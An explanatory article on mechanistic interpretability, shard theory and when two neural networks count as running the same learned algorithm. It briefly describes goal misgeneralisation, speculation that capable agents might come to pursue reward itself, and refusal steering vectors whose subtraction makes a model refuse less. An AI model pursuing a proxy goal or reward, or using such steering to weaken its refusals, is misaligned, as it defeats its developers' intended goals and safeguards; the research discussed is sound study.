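# Learned algorithms in neural networks and whether mechanistic accounts of them generalise across models

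## Learned algorithms and how researchers study them

A neural network is a computer program built from many simple arithmetic units, and its behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers choose the layout of the units and a training procedure that sets the weights. A learned algorithm is the series of steps by which the trained network turns an input into an output. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) used the term in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* for whatever a training process produces, to distinguish it from the algorithm that does the training. Nobody writes the learned algorithm, and Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) observed in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers almost never understand it either.

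Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to describe learned algorithms in terms of a network's internal parts, and such a description is called a mechanistic account. They test an account by changing those parts and checking whether the network's behaviour changes as predicted. Researchers usually develop an account by analysing a single network, and it is unclear how much of it holds for networks with a different architecture, random initialisation or kind of training.

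### How training leaves an algorithm in the weights

Training usually starts from random weights. The training program feeds the network an example, say a photograph with the label "dog", and computes a loss, a number that grows as the network's output departs from the label. It then computes the gradient of the loss, which gives, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. Gradient descent moves all the weights a small step the other way. With θ for the weights, L(θ) for the average loss over a batch of examples and η for the step size, one update is

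θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

A training run repeats this many thousands of times. The updates build up whatever most helps the network separate dogs from cats, which may be a sharper edge detector. Eventually the weights together carry out a procedure that gets the training examples right.

In its simplest form, the training loss depends only on the network's outputs for the training examples. Two sets of weights that produce the same outputs on those examples have the same loss, even if they compute those outputs in different ways. The loss therefore constrains the network's outputs on the training data, but it does not determine which algorithm produces them or how the network will behave on new kinds of input.

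In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained networks to label strings of brackets as true or false, using data that fitted two rules equally well. The equal-count rule accepts a string if it has the same number of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from left to right, closing brackets never outnumber opening ones at any point. The training data contained only strings that satisfy both rules, such as "(())", or neither, such as "((()". The researchers kept 1,000 strings for testing that satisfy only the equal-count rule, such as "))((".

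They trained 270 small transformers, an architecture described below, with different depths, widths, starting weights and orders of data. All 270 reached at least 99% accuracy on strings like those in training, but they differed on the separating strings. Sixty-six always followed the equal-count rule there, and only three always followed the nesting rule. Eighteen went by the first bracket alone. This shortcut cannot explain their success on ordinary strings, because it mislabels half of the negative examples there. Li and colleagues suspect that these networks picked up the shortcut early in training and later learned to suppress it, but only on familiar inputs.

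Some of this variation had identifiable causes. Of the 66 strict equal-counters, 61 had a single layer. When the team trained LSTMs, an older recurrent design, on the same task, none learned equal-count and all leaned towards nesting. But much of the variation was due to chance. Changing only the starting weights, or only the order of the data, could shift accuracy on the separating strings by more than 90 percentage points. Anyone who judged the 270 transformers by their performance on the training task would have described them all the same way.

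### Architectures and training regimes

The simplest architecture in common use is the multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and passes it through a nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The units' values on a given input are the network's activations. A convolutional network, the classic design for images, slides small filters across the picture, so it applies the same detectors at every position. A recurrent network reads a sequence one element at a time and updates a hidden state that carries information forward. The LSTM is a recurrent network with gates that control what the state keeps.

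Transformers, which underlie most current language models, handle sequences differently. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and maintains a vector of numbers for each token position. This running vector is the residual stream. Attention heads move information between positions: each head computes how much weight one position should give to the others and adds a correspondingly weighted mixture of their contents. MLP blocks then transform each position separately. Leaving aside some rescaling, the stream h after layer ℓ is

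h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

so its final value is the initial encoding of the token plus the sum of everything that the components have added. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, name this additive structure as a main reason why transformers lend themselves to dissection.

State-space models such as Mamba return to recurrence, replacing attention with a hidden state that they update at each token. The current input determines what the state keeps and what it drops. Mixture-of-experts models replace one MLP block with several "experts", from eight to more than 256, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, a 2026 model that *Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) cites, combines both designs in a mixture-of-experts hybrid of Mamba and a transformer.

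The training regime (the data, the objective and their order) varies too. In supervised learning, every example comes with the right answer. Developers first train language models to predict the next token in a text, so the text itself supplies the answer. The network assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the loss is high when the actual token had a low probability. Developers then usually fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, more specialised dataset. In reinforcement learning, the network chooses actions and receives a numerical reward, and updates make well-rewarded actions more likely. The network's own behaviour therefore helps determine its training data.

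Training can also leave an agent's goal ambiguous, much as in the bracket task. Hubinger and colleagues describe an imaginary agent that is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. During training, "go to doors" and "go to red things" earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, the agent may competently head for the red objects instead of the doors.

### Features, circuits and the methods for finding them

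One of the two main units of description in mechanistic accounts is the feature, a property of the input or the task that a network represents internally, such as "this text is in French" or "there is a wall to the left". Researchers have often found single neurons that respond to several unrelated things, so many look for features as directions in the space of activations, that is, as particular combinations of neurons. Under Barez and colleagues' definition, a feature's activation should also predict the presence of the concept it represents, and changing that activation should change the behaviour associated with the concept.

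A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that together carry out a task. The standard example in transformers is the induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences. Suppose a text contains "Marie Curie" and later "Marie" again. An attention head in an earlier layer adds information about the previous token to each token's representation. A second head, at the new "Marie", uses this information to find the token that followed "Marie" last time, and raises the probability of "Curie". Researchers can use this account of the parts and their roles to predict what should fail if they disable one of them.

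Researchers can look for a feature by training a probe, a small classifier that takes a network's activations as input and predicts some property, such as the tense of a sentence. If a simple probe succeeds on new examples, the activations contain information about the property. Belinkov (2021) reviewed the technique and its limitations in *Probing Classifiers*. The most important limitation here is that information can be present in a network without affecting what the network does.

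Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed that probes can recover information a network doesn't need for its task. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and filtered the training data so that every main verb was in the past tense, which meant tense could not help with the task. Probes still recovered tense from the networks' sentence representations with 78% to 83% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Networks trained on the same amount of unfiltered data scored about the same. Much of the information came from the ready-made word vectors the networks started with. In a comparison on the full training data, using random word vectors instead lowered the probes' accuracy on tense to between 60% and 63%, still above chance. When a probe succeeds, researchers still need a causal experiment to test whether the network uses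 the information.

Activation patching is the usual causal experiment. Sharkey and colleagues illustrate it with two prompts, "the capital of France is" and "the capital of Italy is". The researcher records the model's activations on the Italian prompt, then runs the model on the French prompt while overwriting one component's activations with the recorded ones. If the answer moves from Paris towards Rome, that component carries information that the answer depends on. The choice of prompts limits what the experiment can detect. Both answers here are cities, so patching between these prompts cannot locate whatever makes the model answer with a city. A related method, ablation, removes a component's contribution or replaces it with something uninformative.

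The bracket networks show that attention heads can predict a behaviour and yet hinder it. Some of their heads singled out the positions at which a string broke the nesting rule. Among the two- and three-layer networks, 96% of those with a head that did this on ordinary strings labelled most of the separating strings as the nesting rule requires. But when Li and colleagues forced all attention to be uniform, networks with the more common type of these heads followed the nesting rule better than before.

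The same experiment also shows that a component can matter on some inputs even if causal tests on others suggest it doesn't. Uniform attention lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6% on average, but it had large effects on the separating strings. This may be because the network has backup routes that work only in familiar conditions. So even within one network, researchers have to establish the range of inputs for which a mechanistic account holds.

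Probes and patching require a guess about what to look for. Sparse autoencoders need less of one. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rewrites an activation vector h as a longer list z, most of whose entries are zero, and then reconstructs h from z. Its training minimises

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where D is the reconstruction step, the second term penalises the total size of the entries in z, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. Each entry is a candidate feature, and researchers work out what it stands for by looking at the inputs that activate it. The candidates are often readable, but they are not a complete inventory. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers substituted the reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million entries for activations in OpenAI's GPT-4, the model predicted text only as well as one built with a tenth of GPT-4's training compute. The result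 also depends on the autoencoder's own training data: autoencoders trained on general text tended to lack a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat transcripts had one.

Researchers use steering vectors to test whether a direction in a model's activations influences its behaviour. To build one for refusal, they commonly average the activations over prompts that the model refuses and subtract the average over prompts that it answers. Adding a multiple of this vector to the activations while the model runs makes refusal more likely, and subtracting it makes refusal less likely. This is good evidence that the direction influences refusal, but weaker evidence about how the model normally produces refusals. Barez and colleagues warn that the added vector may disturb several features at once or work through a pathway that the model does not ordinarily use.

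### The narrow sample of networks studied so far

Researchers have used these methods on a narrow range of models. Sharkey and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that the vast majority of mechanistic research had covered three model families: convolutional image models, transformer text models based on Google's BERT, and transformer text models based on OpenAI's GPT series. They considered it a fairly open question whether the findings extend further. In late 2026, Barez and colleagues found that researchers had developed and evaluated the methods in their survey still predominantly on transformers that predict the next token. Researchers have adapted steering vectors and circuit analysis to two recurrent designs, Mamba and RWKV, with varying success. But a tool that works on a new architecture may reveal a different algorithm there, so adapting a method successfully does not settle whether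 earlier conclusions also hold.

In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) treats generalisation across models as a sampling problem. Each trained network is one instance, fixed by its architecture, initial weights and training data. Researchers who find a circuit in GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, need grounds for deciding which other instances should have it. Unlike opinion pollsters, interpretability researchers mostly cannot say which population their sample is meant to represent, and they tend to study whichever models are open and convenient. Trott notes a precedent in cognitive science, where researchers long drew conclusions about human minds from English speakers in Western industrialised countries.

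Much of the field's practical value depends on whether mechanistic accounts generalise across models. Detailed circuit analysis takes a lot of resources, often too many for the largest models, so researchers work out their accounts on small ones. Sharkey and colleagues compare this with biologists' use of fruit flies and mice. This approach works only if the findings carry over, and developers keep changing architectures and training methods. Separately trained networks might learn the same algorithms but different internal representations (weak rather than strong universality). Barez and colleagues point out that even a complete account of one network could then fail for another.

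Shard theory describes a reinforcement learning agent's values as computations that past reinforcement has strengthened and that particular contexts activate. Applying this description to learned algorithms in general means generalising across both architectures and training regimes.

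## How shard theory is extended from reinforcement learning agents to other networks

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner developed shard theory in 2022 to explain how people and reinforcement learning agents come to value things. In their standard example, a baby happens to sip from a pouch of apple juice, and the taste of sugar triggers a reward signal in its brain. The signal strengthens the computations that led to the sip, such as one that moves an arm towards any pouch in the middle of the visual field, so they become more likely to run when a pouch next appears. Once the baby has a rough model of the room, it can also learn to turn round for a pouch behind it. Pope and Turner call this collection of juice-related influences a juice-shard.

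A shard is a contextually activated computation that influences behaviour and that past reinforcement has strengthened. It is most active in situations like those where the reinforcement happened. Some shards are simple if-then reflexes, while others can use the agent's model of the world to favour plans that lead to a particular outcome, such as getting juice.

On this account, reward shapes the agent but is not what the agent wants. The baby was dealing with juice when the sugar arrived, so the reward strengthened computations about juice. Turner describes a robot whose trainer presses a reward button whenever the robot puts rubbish in a bin, which strengthens its routines for recognising and moving rubbish. If the robot later works out what the button does, it has no particular motive to press it, because its training never strengthened a routine for pursuing button presses.

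Turner limits the argument to policy-gradient methods, the family described below, and has since revised it. In an early version, Turner wrote that reward strengthens only existing computations, but updates can also create new ones. Turner withdrew a supporting argument in 2025 because language models are trained on text about reward before their reinforcement learning begins. Reinforcement learning could therefore strengthen existing thoughts about reward.

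### From rewards to labels

In a summary on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, David Udell and Noosphere89 describe shard theory as an approach to explaining human values, the learned values of reinforcement learning agents and, "to a lesser extent", learned algorithms in machine learning generally. Udell justifies the last extension by arguing that supervised learning is a kind of reinforcement learning, since feedback determines how the weights change in both. The difference is that a supervised network's outputs don't affect what it observes later. An agent that turns left at a junction sees different things from one that turns right, but a classifier gets the same next photograph whether or not it labels the current one correctly. However, Udell was less confident in the theory's predictions about language models than in those about reinforcement learning agents.

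The mathematics bears out much of this classification. A reinforcement learning agent's policy, π, assigns a probability π(a|s) to each action a in situation s. After the agent takes an action, a policy-gradient method changes the weights θ in proportion to

A(s, a) ∇ log π(a|s)

The gradient term is the direction in which the weights must move to make that action more likely in that situation. The advantage, A, measures how much better the action turned out than expected. If it is negative, the weights move the opposite way. Supervised training usually minimises cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct answer y. Its update is proportional to

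∇ log π(y|s)

This is the policy-gradient formula with the correct answer in place of the agent's own action and an advantage that is always 1. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) describes supervised fine-tuning of language models in these terms, as reinforcement learning on answers that another model wrote.

Suppose a network gives three possible answers the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the third is correct. The network computes these probabilities from three output numbers called logits, by exponentiating them and rescaling the results so that they sum to 1. To make an answer more likely, the gradient adds 1 to that answer's logit and subtracts each answer's probability from its own logit. Cross-entropy therefore moves the logits along

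(0, 0, 1) − (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) = (−0.5, −0.3, 0.8)

Now let the same network learn by trial and error, with a reward of 1 for the third answer and 0 for the others. It tries the third answer only a fifth of the time. The expected policy-gradient update is

0.2 × (−0.5, −0.3, 0.8) = (−0.1, −0.06, 0.16)

On average, then, the two methods push this network in the same direction, but reinforcement learning pushes a fifth as hard.

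Individual trials look less alike. Reinforcement learning programs usually subtract a baseline, an estimate of the average reward, which is 0.2 here. With the standard estimator, as *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (2021) sets it out, the three possible trials give these updates:

| Answer tried | Probability | Reward minus baseline | Change to the three logits |
|---|---|---|---|
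| First | 0.5 | −0.2 | (−0.1, 0.06, 0.04) |
| Second | 0.3 | −0.2 | (0.1, −0.14, 0.04) |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.8 | (−0.4, −0.24, 0.64) |

The rows, weighted by their probabilities, add up to the expected update above. But half the time the network tries the first answer, learns only that it was a poor choice, and raises the wrong second answer by more than the correct third one. A label never has this effect, because it always identifies the right answer.

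### The same direction with different weights

The factor of 0.2 in the example is the network's own probability of success, p. Reinforcement learning on a right-or-wrong reward follows the gradient of p, while cross-entropy follows the gradient of log p, which is the gradient of p divided by p. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) works out how this affects training on many examples. If a network gets one example right 90% of the time and another 1% of the time, cross-entropy multiplies the gradient of p by about 1.1 for the first and by 100 for the second, while plain reinforcement learning leaves both unchanged. GRPO, a common method for training language models, falls in between, with a factor of about 10 for the harder example. The methods can therefore move the weights in different directions over a whole batch, even though they move them in the same direction on any single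 example.

To see how much this matters, the researchers trained two versions of ResNet-50, a convolutional image classifier, on the ImageNet photograph collection. One learned from labels with cross-entropy. The other guessed a class and received a reward of 1 if the guess was right. Starting from low success rates, the version trained on rewards made no meaningful progress, even with very many guesses per image, while the version trained on labels improved steadily.

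They also found a way to move gradually from reinforcement learning to cross-entropy training. Ordinary reinforcement learning averages its updates over all attempts, and the modified version averages only over the successful ones. If no attempt succeeds, the network doesn't update on that example. In the three-answer example with four attempts, the modified method's average update is 0.59 times the cross-entropy update, because the chance of at least one success is 0.59. With 16 attempts, this rises to 0.97. On ImageNet, the modified method closely tracked cross-entropy once it had enough attempts. Udell's classification therefore looks sound for tasks with a single step and one right answer.

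The weighting still has large effects on what a network learns. In *On the Generalization of SFT*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) derived the same relationship in the other direction, rewriting the supervised update as a policy gradient whose reward for matching the expert's answer is divided by p. They suspected that this division made models overfit rare examples, so they cancelled it by multiplying each token's loss by the model's current probability for that token. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small language model, averaged 15.9% on five mathematics benchmarks before fine-tuning, 18.0% after ordinary fine-tuning, and 31.6% after the reweighted version.

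Removing this factor improved results for Wu and colleagues, while adding it improved them in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*. The source of the answers may explain the difference. Wu and colleagues' model was copying someone else's solutions, some of which it gave very low probability, while the other model was learning from its own successes. Either way, calling both regimes "reinforcement" isn't enough to predict what they will produce.

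### Learning from one's own behaviour

A reinforcement learning agent has to produce an action before training can strengthen it. If the best action has a probability close to zero, the agent will almost never try it, so its policy-gradient updates won't reflect how good that action is. A supervised network learns from a fixed set of answers, and cross-entropy loss pushes hardest towards the correct answer when the network gives it a probability close to zero.

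Turner relies on this difference when arguing that agents often fail to maximise reward even in training. If a glitch gave AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing agent, a million points for a sequence of 300 precise actions, training would not teach AlphaStar to exploit it, because the agent would almost certainly never stumble on the sequence. The argument does not carry over directly to supervised learning, where somebody could put the sequence in the training data.

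Rewards can also be sparse. A game may give one reward after hundreds of moves, and a simple method will then strengthen useless moves along with useful ones. A language model in training, by contrast, is given the correct answer for every token.

Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning also differ in their baselines. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that supervised fine-tuning in effect uses a baseline of zero, so every demonstration counts as an equally large success. In reinforcement learning, the baseline usually rises as the agent improves. The paper proposes giving supervised training a moving baseline too, equal to the model's current probability of success. If the model gave the correct answer a probability of 0.2, the advantage would be 0.8, and once that probability reached 0.99, the advantage would be 0.01.

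Two sets of experiments on language models suggest that the source of the training data matters most, at least for how much a model changes. *RL's Razor* (2025) compared four kinds of fine-tuning, in which the model learned either from its own answers or from a fixed set of answers, and either with or without wrong answers as negative examples. Both methods that used the model's own answers performed as well on the new task as the other two, but changed the model's outputs on that task much less. Including negative examples was not the critical factor.

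*Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports similar results for forgetting, the loss of older skills during fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, and neither the advantage term nor the usual penalty for drifting from the original model was necessary for this effect. Supervised fine-tuning could also limit forgetting if the model generated new training answers at the start of every pass through the data. Answers generated once, before training, did not help in the same way.

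Under Udell's definition, supervised learning lacks only one feature of reinforcement learning, the influence of outputs on later training data. These experiments suggest that this influence has large effects, which complicates a simple extension of shard theory. However, they measured only outputs and skills, so they don't show whether the internal computations differ in kind.

### What a network without actions can share

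Some of the theory carries over easily. When a network learns from an example, the gradient for a weight is the activation of the unit before it multiplied by an error signal from the unit after it. If a unit is inactive on a photograph of a dog, the weights leading out of it get no update from that photograph. Training therefore mostly adjusts the parts of the network that were active on the example, and the change has most effect on later inputs that activate the same parts. This holds whether the error signal comes from a label or a reward, so an image classifier can also have contextually activated computations that training has strengthened.

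The distinction between a training objective and a goal also applies to other networks. On the podcast AXRP, Pope pointed out that developers trained GPT-4 to minimise prediction error, but that this isn't its goal. The bracket networks likewise shared a training objective but followed different rules on new strings.

Values are harder to extend to other networks. Pope and Turner define a value as a contextual influence on decision-making, and a classifier makes decisions only in a weak sense. On AXRP, Pope divided human values into two parts. The first is a tendency to come up with certain plans. People who want to get someone's mother out of a burning building think of the fire brigade, not of blowing up the building so that her body flies out. The second is a preference between the plans they have thought of. A language model could plausibly learn the first part from predicting human text,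 without any rewards, but the second needs some process that compares plans.

In shard theory, active shards also bid for plans, meaning that they influence a planner in ways that have previously led it to choose what they favour. Shards compete over time as well. Lawrence Chan (2022), in *Shard Theory in Nine Theses*, gives the example of a health-related shard that steers a person away from a candy store. The candy-shard then doesn't activate, so it gets no reinforcement and gradually loses influence. This requires a computation that can affect which situations the learner will meet, and hence which of its other computations training will strengthen. The computations inside an ordinary classifier can't do that, and they compete only in that raising the probability of one answer lowers the others.

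During pretraining, a language model learns from fixed text, so it cannot steer towards the examples it will learn from. When it writes, its own tokens become its input, so it can steer what it sees next, but its weights have usually stopped changing. When developers train it with reinforcement learning on its own answers, it can steer and its weights also change. Pope thinks most of the cognition in people and language models comes from prediction, with a little reinforcement learning on top to direct it. If that is right, most of what a language model has learned developed without the competition that shard theory describes.

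### Shards as cached behaviour

Beren Millidge's *An ML Interpretation of Shard Theory* offers a reading that applies to more kinds of network. Millidge distinguishes direct from amortised inference. A chess program that searches through possible moves at every turn uses direct inference. An amortised system does most of its computation during training, when it learns a function that maps a position straight to a move. Policy-gradient training produces amortised functions, so shards are, in effect, cached behaviours. A supervised classifier is amortised in the same sense.

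Caching alone doesn't explain why behaviour should divide into shards. Millidge interprets the theory as making the empirical claim that training builds several loosely connected circuits, each of which favours some behaviour and activates according to how closely the current situation resembles past rewarded ones. The network then combines their outputs into probabilities. But a network might instead use most of its computation to identify the situation, then select a single response. Or it might be one tightly connected circuit in which each update slightly alters everything.

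The evidence available to Millidge was mixed and seemed to vary with architecture. In InceptionV1, a convolutional image model, researchers had found detectors for curves, fur and dogs that build on one another and share many parts. In transformers, they had isolated more self-contained circuits, such as the induction circuit. Millidge suggests that the additive residual stream may encourage such circuits. If so, whether a network has anything like shards would depend partly on its architecture.

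Millidge also said that the theory seemed to reinvent parts of behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained behaviour through conditioning. A reply to the essay called behaviourism wrong and importantly different from shard theory. One difference is that shard theory makes claims about internal computations, which an account of stimuli and responses can leave out.

### Nine theses, and the claim about architecture

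Chan set out the theory's main claims as they stood in December 2022. In brief, they are:

1. Agents are best understood as collections of shards.
2. Most shards concern things in the agent's model of the world, such as juice, and not raw sensations.
3. Active shards bid for plans in ways that reinforcement has shaped.
4. The reward function is a poor model of what the agent pursues.
5. Shards that pursue goals strategically will take control from those that act more like reflexes.
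6. The formation of values is very path dependent and relatively independent of architecture.
7. Developers can reliably shape an agent's final values by varying the rewards and their order.
8. A mismatch between the reward function and the learned goal is not a separate problem for AI safety, because developers could learn to produce good values in spite of it.
9. The theory is a good model of how human values form.

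The sixth thesis combines two claims. The first is strong path dependence, meaning that the course of training has a large effect on the values an agent ends up with. Chan illustrates a weak version with an agent that starts with low value estimates for all actions and always takes the action with the highest estimate. Once one route earns some reward, the agent rates it above everything it hasn't tried and repeats it forever. Shard theorists expect strong path dependence from almost all current reinforcement learning methods, including most policy-gradient methods.

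That agent gets stuck because it fails to explore. Supervised networks don't have this problem, but they can still be path dependent. Chan cites experiments in which researchers fine-tuned the same BERT language model with different seeds and data orders, and got models that generalised differently. The bracket networks varied in the same way. This half of the thesis seems to extend beyond agents, but it needs a different explanation in supervised networks.

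The other claim is that architecture matters relatively little. As Chan puts it, a sufficiently large transformer and a sufficiently large convolutional network should arrive at qualitatively similar values if they receive the same training data in the same order. Chan says that shard theorists "sometimes" make this claim, and calls it very controversial. Many deep learning researchers look for architectures with built-in tendencies that would make networks learn more like humans.

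Chan was undecided about the claim. Different architectures often have comparable abilities at a similar scale, which supports it, but small transformers and MLPs learn noticeably different mechanisms for the same modular-addition task. Chan also expected future architectures to differ mainly in how they combine large transformers, and thought these differences might affect how values form more than existing architectural differences do.

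One defender has since narrowed the claim in an online discussion. In this version, architecture can affect values only through the agent's capabilities and the reward signals it receives. Deafness, for example, should influence a person's values in the same way whether it comes from the ear or the brain. This claim is more plausible but much weaker, since architecture strongly affects what a network can learn. It also leaves out cases where two architectures can both learn a task but tend to learn it differently, as the single-layer transformers and the LSTMs did with the bracket task. Those networks had no values, so the result doesn't refute the claim about agents, but it is evidence against extending architecture independence to learned algorithms in general.

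The two halves of the thesis also make each other harder to test. If a new seed can change an agent's values, a single transformer and a single convolutional network may differ just by chance. Researchers would need to train many of each and check whether the networks differ more between architectures than between seeds.

### Objections and replies

Chan accepts that reward is not always what an agent pursues, but thinks it is a good first approximation. Reinforcement learning selects for agents that get high reward. In a narrow task, many things may correlate perfectly with reward, and an agent could pursue any of them. As the range of tasks grows, fewer of these substitutes still lead to high reward, so training should favour agents that represent reward and aim for it directly. Chan expects the same pressure to remove many of the idiosyncratic values that path dependence might produce.

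Turner replied in the comments that such selection arguments need a mechanism, because gradient descent updates an agent based on what happened in training, not on how it would behave elsewhere. Turner estimated a roughly 2–5% chance that agents end up making decisions mainly based on something very close to reward, but about a 60% chance that they value reward to some extent. Another commenter answered that trained networks often generalise as their designers intended, giving the example of agents that learn an Atari game and usually still play well from a new starting position.

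A third participant sided with Turner and added that generalisation depends strongly on both the selection process and the architecture. This supports Turner's position on reward over Chan's, but it is hard to reconcile with the thesis that architecture matters little.

Shard theory may not remain true of an agent that keeps getting more capable. In a March 2026 discussion, *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, one contributor found it a fairly good description of how current language models make decisions, but expected more intelligent and reflective systems to become more coherent, and perhaps to pursue reward itself or a single goal. This expectation is similar to the theory's own fifth thesis, that strategic shards take control.

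In *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims*, Leon Lang raises a more basic doubt about whether the idea of a shard predicts anything. Lang defines shards as sets of computations that were useful for steering towards reward in the past. Suppose an agent makes a useless move just before a rewarded one. Training will probably strengthen the computations behind both, but those behind the useless move do not fit the definition. An agent then contains shards and other computations, and it is hard to see what observation would count against this. The definition does imply that actions leading to reward will become more likely after the next update. Lang calls this "somewhat tautological", and it nearly restates the policy-gradient formula.

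The same problem affects the extension to supervised learning. Cross-entropy training is bound to strengthen computations that help produce the right label, so finding them in a classifier would not be evidence for shard theory. The more substantial claims, which could be false of a particular network, are that shards are inactive most of the time, that they work largely independently, and that each adds its own contribution to the probabilities of the actions it favours. Lang takes no position on these claims and recommends looking inside trained policies to test them.

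A defender of shard theory who replied to Lang agreed with most of the analysis but emphasised the critic, a component that helps many agents learn by estimating how promising each state is. Training can strengthen an action because the critic's estimate went up, even if no reward follows. The defender considered steering towards such increases more central to shards than steering towards reward. This helps explain why agents might care about things that never brought them reward, but it doesn't tell researchers how to find a shard.

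Chan knew of no precise definition of a shard and no procedure for identifying the shards in a given agent. The theory also does not specify what form bids take, how much weight each shard has or how a planner combines them. Chan asked for a working formalism, even a toy one, and suggested looking for shards in small reinforcement learning agents and measuring path dependence and architecture independence directly. Turner has since reported evidence of several situational shards in a maze-solving agent. But without a general procedure for identifying shards, researchers cannot yet list the shards in one network and check whether a network with another architecture has the same ones.

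## When two networks count as running the same algorithm

To check whether a mechanistic account carries over to another network, researchers need a standard for calling two learned algorithms the same. It has to be stricter than matching outputs, because different algorithms can produce the same outputs, but looser than matching weights, because networks with different weights can carry out the same computation.

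### Same outputs, different algorithms

Exclusive or (XOR) takes two bits, x and y, and returns 1 if exactly one of them is 1. A network with two hidden units can compute it as OR minus AND. The OR unit outputs 1 if x + y exceeds 0.5, and the AND unit outputs 1 if x + y exceeds 1.5. Another network can add the outputs of two different units, one that outputs 1 if x − y exceeds 0.5 and one that outputs 1 if y − x does.

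| x, y | OR | AND | OR minus AND | x but not y | y but not x | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two networks give the same outputs on all four inputs, but they respond differently when a unit is switched off. When both bits are 1, switching off the AND unit in the OR-minus-AND network changes the output from 0 to 1. Switching off either unit in the one-sided network has no effect, because both are already at 0. The networks also differ on other inputs. If x and y are both 0.4, the OR-minus-AND network outputs 1 and the one-sided network outputs 0.

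### Different weights, same computation

Now take a network that multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W₁ to get a hidden layer h, and multiplies h by W₂ to get its output y, with no nonlinear function in between. Let R be any rotation of the hidden layer. Its transpose Rᵀ undoes it, so RᵀR is the identity. Replace W₁ with RW₁ and W₂ with W₂Rᵀ:

h′ = RW₁x = Rh

y′ = W₂Rᵀh′ = W₂RᵀRW₁x = W₂W₁x = y

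The new network can differ from the old one in every weight, and its hidden units can respond to different things. But it gives the same output for every input, because only the coordinates of the hidden layer have changed.

With a nonlinearity between the two matrices, rotating the hidden activations and then undoing the rotation usually changes the output. If the network applies a function σ to each hidden unit separately, the rotated version outputs W₂Rᵀσ(Rh), and the rotations cancel only if σ(Rh) = Rσ(h). Suppose σ replaces negative numbers with zero and R is a quarter turn that takes (1, 1) to (−1, 1). Rotating (1, 1) and then applying σ gives (0, 1), while applying σ first and then rotating gives (−1, 1). Some changes still leave the output the same, such as swapping two hidden units together with all their connections.

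Barez and colleagues explain that individual axes are meaningful in some parts of a transformer but not in others. No operation in the residual stream singles out particular axes, so rotating the stream preserves the computation if the components that read from it and write to it are changed to match. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether the 50th number in the residual stream means the same thing in two models. Inside an MLP block, however, the nonlinearity acts on each unit separately, which makes the individual axes meaningful.

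### Weak and strong universality

Barez and colleagues distinguish two hypotheses about separately trained networks. Under weak universality, the networks converge on the same algorithms or recurring computational patterns, even if they encode them through different internal representations. Strong universality also requires the representations to converge on a shared canonical form.

If training sometimes produced the OR-minus-AND network and sometimes the one-sided one, that would count against even weak universality. A network and its rotated copy satisfy the weak version. They also satisfy the strong version, unless a change of coordinates counts as a different representation. Researchers who compare representations usually choose measures that ignore rotations.

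The survey finds support for weak universality in attention patterns, features and circuits that recur across models, tasks and scales. The support for strong universality is more limited and comes mostly from measures of representational similarity. Recent studies have found those results fragile.

### Five ways for components to correspond

"The same algorithm" can still mean several things when researchers compare components. Trott proposes five axes along which parts of two models might correspond. One example of such a part is the induction head, the later of the two heads in the "Marie Curie" circuit, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the token that followed it then will come next.

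| Axis | A claim that two models have the same induction head |
|---|---|
| Functional | Both models have a head that does this job. |
| Positional | The heads are in the same layer, or at the same relative depth, such as halfway through the model. |
| Developmental | The heads appear at the same point in training, such as after 2 billion tokens. |
| Relational | Both heads rely on an earlier head that attends to the previous token. |
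| Configurational | The heads' weights lie in the same region of weight space. |

Models can be similar on some axes and differ on others. In Trott's measurements on Pythia, a family of open language models, heads that attend to the previous token appeared at consistent times in training but in less consistent places in the network. Induction heads are similar across models on four axes: they occur in models of various sizes, develop similarly, work with a previous-token head, and tend to have similar relative positions. A head's number within its layer is arbitrary, however, so there is no reason to expect head 3 of layer 5 to do the same job in two models.

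Trott thinks function is probably the only strictly necessary axis, but argues that agreement on other axes makes it more likely that two circuits really are alike. The relational axis seems especially useful because a head could continue repeated sequences just as well by a different method, locating the earlier token by its position in the text without help from a previous-token head.

### Matching interventions

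Causal abstraction defines precisely when a high-level algorithm describes a network. Interventions on the algorithm's variables must have the same effects as matching interventions on the network's parts. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates this with a task from research on animal and infant cognition. The learner sees two pairs of objects and must judge whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both are matched or both are mismatched. The correct answer is yes for "AA BB" and "AB CD", and no for "AB CC".

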